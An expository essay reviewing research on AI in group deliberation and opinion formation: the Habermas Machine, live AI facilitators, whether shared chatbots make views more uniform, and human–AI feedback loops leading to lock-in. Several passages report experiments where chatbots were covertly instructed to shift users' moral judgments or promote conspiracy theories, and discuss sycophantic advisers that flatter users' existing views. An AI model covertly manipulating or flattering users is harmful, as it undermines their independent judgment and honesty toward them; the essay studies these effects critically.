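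Participants reported no change in their view after 60 percent of the discussions. Yet after 67 percent, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change and still preferred the group statement to their own. The machine may have expressed their view more clearly, or the statement may have been broad enough to fit views that still differed.

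### What happened to minority opinions

The researchers also used a language model that represents text as numbers to measure how far each opinion and group statement leaned toward yes or no. From this they estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which gives the minority more influence but keeps the statement on the majority's side.

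Members' own ratings, however, shifted on average toward the side the majority had started on. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority in only 20 to 26 percent. Groups therefore became more uniform and somewhat more polarized, whereas the groups in 21 Deliberative Polls had moved slightly toward the midpoint. A minority can win concessions in the text and still lose supporters. Lena, for example, might drop her opposition once the statement mentions waiting time. We can't tell from the experiments whether she would have been persuaded or merely appeased.

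The average weight can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. If three statements give the minority a weight of 0.48 and a fourth gives it none, the average is 0.36. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore argues for guaranteeing minority influence in every deliberation. This matters especially when a group needs to hear one particular objection to discover that it is wrong.

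Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, and agreement rose again. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

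The researchers checked whether bias in the statements had caused these shifts. Groups that saw more statements leaning toward yes were not significantly more likely to move toward yes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test measured only which way the statements leaned, so it could have missed a misleading argument if the machine had given the same one to every group. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which might have exposed such an error.

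The original team ran these repetitions, and there seems to be no published independent replication of the main experiments. Later studies have mostly tested other ways of using AI in a discussion.

### Does approval reward vague statements?

Suppose the machine adds a fourth draft for the hospital committee: "We should allocate organs in a way that is fair to everyone." Carla ranks it first. Lena and Marco rank it second, after "Age plays no part", while Ana and Ben rank it third and "Age plays no part" last. The new draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins the election, but it doesn't help the committee decide who gets the next kidney.

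Researchers who build such systems know about this problem. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, warns that an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. The outside raters' judgments suggest that the Habermas Machine usually wrote better statements than this in small groups. But the raters compared its statements with those of amateur mediators, and a statement can be informative about most of an issue while avoiding the one point in dispute.

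*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined". Approval ratings can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording that was acceptable enough to all of them. A simple test would be to show several pairs of patients to members who approve a statement and ask which patient in each pair the statement favors. If Ana and Lena approve the same statement but choose different patients, they agree on less than their ratings suggest.

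Other critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants contribute only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who called consensus "unattainable" and asked only that people be open to reaching it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of AI-generated agreement.

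Palomo Hernández goes too far when he argues that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed, since many participants changed their positions. But he is right that they did not change them by arguing with one another. Working alone protects people from social pressure, as a secret ballot does, but it also prevents Marco from asking Ana what she means by "fair". Henrik Skaug Sætra adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral.

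Predicting votes also creates a problem. As Revel and Pénigaud note in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the system infers what people want from the opinions they write instead of asking them about each draft. Members do vote on the drafts they see, which corrects some mistakes. But if the system misjudges Lena, it may discard the draft she would have liked before she can vote for it.

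Some systems present several positions instead of looking for one statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and shows where they disagree. Another approach selects a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. The system in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) prompts its language model to write a single clear stance for each group of like-minded people and to avoid summarizing several viewpoints. For the hospital committee, it might produce one statement for the three supporters and another for the two opponents. The committee would still have to choose a policy, but the statements would make its disagreement clear.

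A mediator can also add objections that nobody in the room has raised. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The tool followed the conversation and simulated comments from absent people whom the decision would affect. Participants said it raised perspectives they had not considered, though some comments were too general. A simulated patient might remind the committee about waiting times, but would be a poor substitute for a real patient, who could say when the tool had misunderstood.

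### The designers' answer

The designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, discussed many of these problems in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026). They use James Fishkin's argument that it is hard to combine mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation. A national vote can include everyone equally but requires little thought, while a Deliberative Poll provides equality and thought for only a few hundred people.

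The designers think a machine could handle far more opinions than a human mediator, but they accept that seeking approval from a very large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among sets of ten tables, and finally among the ten sets. People could inspect the statement at every stage. However, if one person at each table holds the same unusual view and every table's statement omits it, the later stages will never consider a view that 100 people share.

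On equality, they acknowledge that the original system had no special method for making its drafts diverse. Its predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English. They propose showing members their predicted rankings so that members can correct errors. Designers could also choose a voting rule that gives minorities more influence. An earlier version of the machine could try to satisfy the most dissatisfied member instead of maximizing average approval. Doing so would help Lena and Marco against a united majority, but it might favor inoffensive wording even more.

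The original machine did not check facts, so it could turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. The designers suggest that AI could supply vetted information or help people explain their views, though they warn that it might lead people to predetermined conclusions. They also say that common ground can include a clear account of what the group disagrees about. This is a good answer to the objection that the machine has to produce agreement. But as long as the machine selects statements by predicted approval, it will choose an honest account of the conflict only if it predicts that members will prefer it to a statement that omits the conflict.

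Their model of good public deliberation is the reform of the American system for allocating kidneys, which critics had accused of treating older people unfairly. After many rounds of public comment, officials adopted a formula with ten variables. The designers think the only serious limitation of this process was that it took 20 years. A faster process would clearly have helped patients, as long as it left them enough time to notice what was missing from a proposed formula.

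### When the AI joins the conversation

The Habermas Machine keeps members apart, but an AI system can also take part in a live discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with 879 people in groups of three. The groups had five minutes to discuss how to divide real donations among three charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout. In the larger of two experiments, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarized, and one with an AI facilitator that intervened when, for instance, members agreed without giving reasons.

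Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Members usually agreed closely even without help, so there was little room for improvement. Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and they wrote slightly fewer messages.

The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Compared with groups that had no AI, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that intervened and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. The researchers had not planned the experiment around this question, so the exact figures are uncertain. The effect shows up only when someone compares many groups, so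 a committee that judged its AI facilitator by how fair the discussion felt would miss it.

### Reflecting with an AI before the group meets

AI can also be used only before the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three without AI.

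The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale. The last row of the table shows how much the distance between each group's two most extreme members shrank during the discussion.

| | AI reflection | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion change before discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Total opinion change | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Convergence during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

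People in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount overall, but those who reflected with AI made more of the change before they met their group. During the discussion, they changed by 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for people who had watched the video. The video watchers' early change of 0.24 points must be mostly inconsistency in how people answer surveys, so AI reflection added about 0.18 points before the discussion.

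This timing could be valuable because someone who reconsiders alone can't be copying the other members or trying to please them. The direction of opinion change was also similar in all three conditions, so the chatbot does not seem to have pushed people toward one side. But disagreement within groups shrank most after AI reflection. Those members may have understood their opponents better, or the chatbot may have led them to similar considerations. The differences in convergence are small, and we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

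Discussions after AI reflection also scored higher on a standard measure of quality, based on whether people justify their views and respect counterarguments. About 62 percent of these groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit appeared only in groups with members on both sides. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased toward a style of argument it had encouraged. A human check of 108 messages supported its scoring, but a larger check would be more convincing.

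### Writing help and the choice of whom to talk to

These experiments all kept people in fixed groups. Online, people can leave a conversation they dislike, so groups may become like-minded without anyone changing their mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) studied this in 80 sessions with 711 people. Participants discussed a controversial topic in small chat groups over four short rounds and could switch groups after each one. In some sessions, an AI system suggested messages that firmly defended the user's own position. In others, it suggested messages that also acknowledged other members' views and looked for common ground.

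With the conciliatory suggestions, people became less likely to share a group with those who agreed with them. The correlation between the opinions of people in the same group fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. The assertive suggestions did not reliably change this correlation, but the groups' average opinions moved further apart than without AI. Simply telling people to be conciliatory had no detectable effect on who talked to whom.

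Only 6.4 percent of participants changed their recorded opinion during a session, while about a third switched groups after each round. The diversity within groups therefore changed mainly because people switched groups. Suppose one group has three people at 2 on a seven-point scale and another has three people at 6. If one person from each group trades places, the average difference between members of the same group rises from zero to 2.7, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Recording a change of opinion was optional, so some participants may have changed their minds without recording it.

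Unlike the Habermas Machine, conciliatory writing help did not bring opinions together, but it kept more people in contact with someone who disagreed with them. But the AI system wrote 37 percent of the messages in those sessions, and participants rarely edited the suggestions they accepted. If Marco sends Ana a friendly message that the AI wrote, she may stay in the conversation but underestimate how strongly he objects.

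## Do people who consult the same AI become more alike?

Suppose each member of the hospital committee asks a chatbot about the age rule the evening before the meeting. The members can't see one another's conversations, so they have no one to copy or please. But if the chatbots all give the same advice and everyone follows it, the members will arrive already agreeing and may mistake their agreement for five independent judgments. A shared AI adviser is one AI model, or several similar ones, that many people consult separately. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that millions of people could take on a model's moral commitments "without ever making" those commitments themselves.

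People who consult AI become more alike only if four conditions hold: many people ask similar models for advice, the models give similar answers, the answers change people's minds, and the changes bring people closer together. The fourth condition doesn't follow from the third, because people who all move the same distance in the same direction differ as much as before. The advice has to draw them toward the same position.

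In that case, small effects could add up. Suppose Ana starts at 0.8 and Lena at 0.2, and each conversation moves them a tenth of the way toward their adviser's position. If they share an adviser at 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.07 after 20 conversations. If Ana's adviser is at 0.7 and Lena's is at 0.3, the gap is still 0.42. The twentieth conversation would probably have less effect than the first, so real people should converge more slowly.

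It also matters whom they would have asked otherwise. Ana and Lena probably each share many views with their own friends. A chatbot might therefore tell each of them something her friends would not, while making the two women more alike.

### How many people ask AI for advice

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Sixty-eight percent had asked AI for advice, 82 percent had used it to look up information and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Almost 40 percent of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with 20 percent in the United States, Canada and Britain. In those three countries, nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

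Much of this use involves a few products. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Very many people clearly ask similar models for advice, but how often they ask about values is less certain, because the 68 percent could include people who wanted help choosing a phone as well as people deciding whether to report a friend.

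### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar any two answers were. Identical answers score 1.

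When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar we should expect good answers to be. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored about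 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implies.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might choose it nearly as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

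Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims, and they did have something to compare the models with. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. A language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the diversity of each system's claims:

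D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. The result is an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one of them accounts for 85 percent of what a system produces and the other three for 5 percent each, D is only 1.8.

AI answers became more diverse over three years in most model families. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an average D of 2,621, about 16 percent below the average of 3,110 for the first 40 pages of Google results for each topic. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7 percent, but that is the amount by which search exceeded GPT-5. The researchers consider the gap a minimum because their method underestimates the diversity of search.

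Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and systems that drew on web pages gave more varied answers than those that relied only on their training. One person is unlikely to read 40 web pages or ask a question in 200 ways, so the figures describe the variety available to a large population. People who open only the first search result would also see much the same thing as each other. The study measured variety only within each system, so it doesn't show how much two systems' answers overlap.

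We can learn little from metaphors and factual claims about how alike the models are on values. The review article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes research in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than people's and most resembled those of people in Western, educated and rich societies. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and running one model many times doesn't show whether several models would agree.

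ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) found that six chatbots backed a policy about 70 percent of the time when the question described it as already in force, but only about 34 percent of the time when the question presented the same trade-off as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind.

A shared preference for existing policies would not make everyone's opinions the same. Staff at a hospital with an age rule would tend to hear reasons for keeping it, while staff at a hospital without one would tend to hear reasons against introducing it. The hospitals would stay different, but staff at each would find it harder to notice if their own policy was wrong.

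### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

Teng and colleagues tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. The participants read about questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgment. The chatbot argued that an act was less serious if the participant had rated it above 5, and more serious if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a second chatbot, which kept the conversation away from morality.

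| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Conversation avoided morality (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and had not moved back two weeks later. The further changes after the first day were too small to distinguish from chance, although the paper reports that the effect grew stronger.

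Some of this could be the usual drift of very high and very low ratings toward the middle, because the chatbot always argued for a less extreme rating. If the neutral conversations covered both high and low ratings, they can't rule this out, because the upward and downward drifts would cancel out in the average. The researchers report that additional analyses did rule it out.

The chatbot's effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer was much less consistent. Someone who now thinks the manager's favoritism is a little less immoral, but would still impose the same penalty, may have reconsidered one case without changing any of their values. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing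 for something.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of AI with that of a human majority. The researchers gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Some participants answered alone. Others joined a video call with six confederates, most of whom answered before them. The rest heard an "AI" give a verdict, either alone or with a sentence or two of reasons, for example that an option "preserves more lives". On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates and the "AI" gave answers that most people would reject. The researchers had recorded the "AI" answers in advance in a robotic voice, and no AI model was involved.

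The researchers report that the AI influenced people about as strongly as the human majority when it gave reasons, and significantly less when it did not. With only about 41 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI with reasons and the majority. The researchers also say they counted answers as conformist if they were close to those of people who answered alone, even though the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group. The ranking of these influences is uncertain until they explain this discrepancy.

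The participants also recorded their answers privately. Among those who faced the human majority, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with less than 3 percent among those who heard the AI's reasons. People apparently hid their disagreement from other people but had little reason to hide it from a machine. If so, a secret ballot would reveal many doubts that people had hidden from a majority, but almost no hidden doubts among people whom an AI had influenced. The researchers think the AI's reasons changed participants' minds. That is plausible, but the confederates gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether a person offering the same reasons would have been equally persuasive.

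Both experiments show that people can be swayed by moral advice from AI, or from something they believe is AI. They don't show how ordinary use affects people, because the researchers designed the chatbot and the recordings to influence them. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether to report a colleague may hear considerations on both sides and keep their original view.

Research on other subjects also shows that a model's instructions strongly affect how it changes people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, and models told to argue against it reduced belief. Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them much less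 effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

Whoever writes the default instructions for a popular model could therefore move many people in the same direction. An instruction to be accurate gives some protection against conspiracy theories. No equally simple instruction works for values, because a chatbot could give Ana and Lena only accurate information about organ transplants and still influence them by choosing which facts to mention.

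AI may influence people's views even when they don't ask it for advice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views, even when they ignored the suggestions. According to Teng and colleagues, the suggestions were biased and swayed even people who had been warned. So this too is evidence about the effects of a slanted system.

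### Agreement with the user or a pull toward the center

A sycophantic AI model, which tends to agree with or flatter whoever is talking to it, can influence people without making them more alike. If Ana tells it that the age rule is fair and Lena tells it that the rule is unfair, it gives each of them reasons for the opinion she already had, and each becomes surer of it.

The table shows how four people's support for the rule would change with different advisers. The sycophantic adviser moves each person a quarter of the way toward the nearer end of the scale. The second adviser always argues for a position of 0.6 and moves each person a quarter of the way there. The third mentions a fact that raises everyone's support by 0.1.

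| | Support for the rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Sycophantic adviser | 0.15, 0.3, 0.7, 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Adviser that argues for 0.6 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Adviser with a persuasive fact | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Only the second adviser makes people more alike. The sycophantic adviser preserves the disagreement but makes both sides less willing to reconsider, so the disagreement may not help them discover mistakes. The third leaves the spread of views unchanged, but if the "fact" is false, everyone now shares an error.

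The experiments by Brauer and colleagues give some reason to expect users' views to harden. Repeating their views made participants more extreme mainly when others in the group reused their arguments, and a chatbot that approvingly restates what a user has said does something similar. People may also like a model that goes along with a doubtful idea. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the ones that argued against it. But these participants were unsure to begin with, so the models were not just repeating their opinions.

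Other evidence suggests that chatbots pull people toward the center. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and toward moderate views closer to those of experts. The chatbots also differed, with Grok steering conversations toward the center-right.

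Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, describes the analysis as a simulation. It is therefore stronger evidence of what chatbots tend to say to people with different views than of how real users respond. A harsher criticism in UnHerd calls the analysis "questionable" by the standards of social science and objects to how it classifies the models politically.

If the finding is right, it counts against the fear that chatbots mostly confirm what people already believe, but it doesn't show that they preserve differences. A chatbot that moves people from both extremes toward the same moderate position makes them more alike, just as the adviser that argues for 0.6 does. This may be an improvement when the experts know the facts. Transplant surgeons can tell the committee how long patients of different ages usually survive, but they have no special authority on whether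 a year of a young person's life should count for more.

People could also drift apart if they choose chatbots that suit their politics. If conservatives mostly use a center-right model and progressives a center-left one, each group could become more uniform while the two stay apart.

A chatbot can also flatter people's conclusions while narrowing their thinking. It might tell both Ana and Lena that they are right and give them the same five considerations about age, survival and fairness. They would still disagree about the rule. But if the list leaves out a lottery, both of them may overlook it.

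### Has writing or reasoning become more uniform?

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes a Nature Human Behaviour study of more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers, essays, social media posts and political speeches. The variety of writing styles dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and heavier use of language models was associated with further declines in the complexity of the language. The overall meaning of the texts did not change.

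The researchers also collected writing from people who had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits. After a language model edited the texts, the writers' traits were harder to infer from them. This is stronger evidence of cause than the trends over time, since many things besides ChatGPT could have affected how people wrote.

The result is mildly reassuring about values, because people can write in a similar style and still say different things. But writing in a similar style does remove some information. The committee may take a former patient's objection more seriously if her letter is blunt than if it is smooth and could have come from anyone.

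Keeping the meaning of a text is also easier when the writer has already decided what to say. People who ask AI for ideas leave more of that decision to the model. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in greater detail, than people who did not, but different users' ideas were more similar. Less creative writers benefited most. Using AI can therefore help each person even though the group considers a narrower range of ideas.

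Sourati and colleagues argue that the same could happen to reasoning. People who learn a method from a school or a book have to apply it themselves, and they adapt it to what they already know. A language model can do the reasoning and give hundreds of millions of people a finished argument. Training rewards models for correct and useful answers rather than for reasoning in different ways, and many models tend to produce explicit, step-by-step arguments.

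Step-by-step reasoning is not always best. In one experiment, GPT-4o learned to classify vehicles by a simple rule with a few exceptions. It took four times as long when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. People also differ in how they reason. Menominee children in the United States often group animals by how they live together, for example in the same habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. If everyone adopted one style, some of these ways of seeing a problem could disappear.

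The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence that reasoning has become more uniform concerns the models rather than their users. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that there are no long-term studies of how relying on AI affects people's reasoning. They also support their claim about the value of diversity with Hong and Page's simulation, whose result depends heavily on the kind of problem.

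For moral questions, the form of an argument could matter as much as its conclusion. Suppose a chatbot usually answers with a list of advantages and disadvantages. That suits a person who wants to save as many years of life as possible. Someone who thinks every patient has a right to an equal chance may think this right doesn't belong on the list, because it limits what the committee may do to gain other benefits. People who get used to such lists may come to treat a right as an advantage to weigh against others, even if no chatbot ever argued against rights.

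### An experiment on values

A decisive experiment would use ordinary chatbots with no instructions to persuade. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss real moral decisions with the same chatbot for six months, or with one of several chatbots that tend to give different answers. A third group would discuss such decisions with friends or look for information online, without using AI. Everyone would report their views privately before the experiment, at the end, and some months later.

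The study would mainly measure the spread of views in each group. If a shared adviser makes people more alike, two users of the same chatbot should end up with more similar views than two users of different chatbots. The third group would show how much views converge without AI, as they did slightly in the control groups of Deliberative Polls. It would be hard to keep this group away from AI for six months, and any secret use would make the effect look smaller than it is.

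The researchers would also need to record each person's initial views. Sycophancy should push people further toward their own side, while a pull toward the center should bring the two sides together. If both effects occur in the same population, the average view might hardly change.

To separate values from factual beliefs, researchers could give everyone the same facts about a case and then ask what should happen. If Ana and Lena agree on the age rule only because a chatbot taught them both the same survival rates, they should already have answered such a question similarly before the experiment. If their answers grow closer even when both are given the same facts, the chatbot has probably changed what they think matters, or how they apply it.

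Participants should also list the options they would consider before seeing any suggested answers, and state the best case against their own view. Their responses could show whether people had stopped considering an option such as a lottery.

Such an experiment would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent fall in the standard deviation of views, assuming that views follow a bell curve and the researchers compare only the final answers. It would need fewer people if the researchers also took starting views into account. Nobody would notice an effect of this size by talking to a few friends, but if it recurred every year, the spread of views would be 40 percent smaller after a decade.

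## Can feedback between people and AI make a narrow consensus last?

A chatbot that draws Ana and Lena toward the same opinion may later learn from them. Developers train language models on text people have written and on people's ratings of the models' answers. If Ana and Lena repeat a chatbot's view of the age rule in articles, forum posts and ratings, that view will appear more often in the next model's training data. People then consult the new model, and the process repeats. Advice from a single model can make people more alike, and this loop could keep them that way.

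The loop can operate even if people write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes the article by hand. Software that detects AI writing would not flag the article, although its substance came from ChatGPT. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether an AI-free baseline still exists, because models already influence what people do before anyone records it as human data.

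### How a small lean grows

Suppose 55 percent of people favor an age rule, and in each round a random half of the population adopts whatever a chatbot tells them. If the chatbot favors the rule in 55 percent of its answers, support stays the same, apart from chance. But if the chatbot exaggerates the majority view, so that its odds of favoring the rule are the square of the odds among people, it favors the rule 60 percent of the time. Support then rises to 57 percent. The next chatbot learns from these people and favors the rule 65 percent of the time. Support reaches 80 percent after five rounds and 99 percent after ten, although nobody has offered a new argument.

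Now suppose that in each round some people make up their minds without AI, perhaps from their experience as patients or nurses, and that 55 percent of them favor the rule. Half of the others follow the chatbot, as before.

| People who decide independently in each round (%) | Support in the long run (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 30 | 72 |
| 50 | 59 |

A few independent people are enough to prevent unanimity, but it takes many to keep support close to 55 percent.

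Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found a similar pattern in a series of simple language models, each of which learned from text produced by the one before. The first learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations, only 20 percent of the rare words in the original training text were left. When 10 percent of each new training text came from the book itself, 49 percent were left, and when half did, 86 percent were. The models lost rare words by chance, not because they favored common ones, and a word missing from one generation's text can't return unless it comes from outside. A filter that kept only the text most typical of a reference sample worked more like the chatbot in the example, and left 2 percent of the rare words.

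### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback between people and AI will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. Their definition of lock-in covers both values and factual beliefs, but their mathematical model covers only factual beliefs, because it concerns a question with a correct numerical answer.

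In the model, people repeatedly measure the quantity, with some random error, and consult one AI but not each other. Each person has a private estimate, the average of their own measurements, and an overall estimate that also includes the AI's. The AI sees the overall estimates, combines them and reports the result. Everyone gives more weight to estimates that come with more confidence, after discounting other people's or the AI's confidence by a trust factor. People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same measurements twice and report too much confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone else.

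If there are N − 1 people, the AI trusts each of them by a factor λ₁, and each of them trusts the AI by a factor λ₂, the population converges on a false estimate when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor that multiplies old confidence on each trip from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both trust factors at 0.11, it is 1.21. Old evidence then gains weight exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount, so the early measurements soon outweigh everything that comes later. With both trust factors at 0.09, it is 0.81, so old confidence shrinks on each trip and everyone approaches the truth.

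This condition seems easy to meet only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged the views of 100 people instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the left side would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own. In the model, any estimate that is not exactly right is "false". The errors of 100 people partly cancel, so the population might settle very close to the truth unless people shared an error from the start.

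The private estimates still approach the truth in every case, so people in a locked-in population would have good evidence against the consensus but give it almost no weight. (The paper's theorem uses the symbol for private estimates, but its proof is about the overall estimates.)

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the model GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debate forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions and the people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions that varied at the start ended up close together near one end of the scale.

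No real people took part, so the AI model's own tendencies may have determined where opinion ended up. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated groups that started with an average opinion of 0.50 and whose members readily believed one another. Groups run on GPT-5.4 converged at 0.50, but groups run on Llama 4 Scout converged at 0.01 because that model kept misreading opinions in the same direction. Simulations like these show that a feedback loop can turn a small bias into a consensus, but they don't measure how much people would defer to a real chatbot.

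### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree, with specific concepts on small branches and general ones near the trunk. Their measure of diversity depends on the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two random concepts from users' messages. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if that branch is the whole tree, 0.5 if it holds a thousand concepts, and 0 if the two concepts are always identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

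Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each of three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, the trend in diversity bent significantly downward. Most other influences change gradually, so these sudden bends suggest that the switches contributed.

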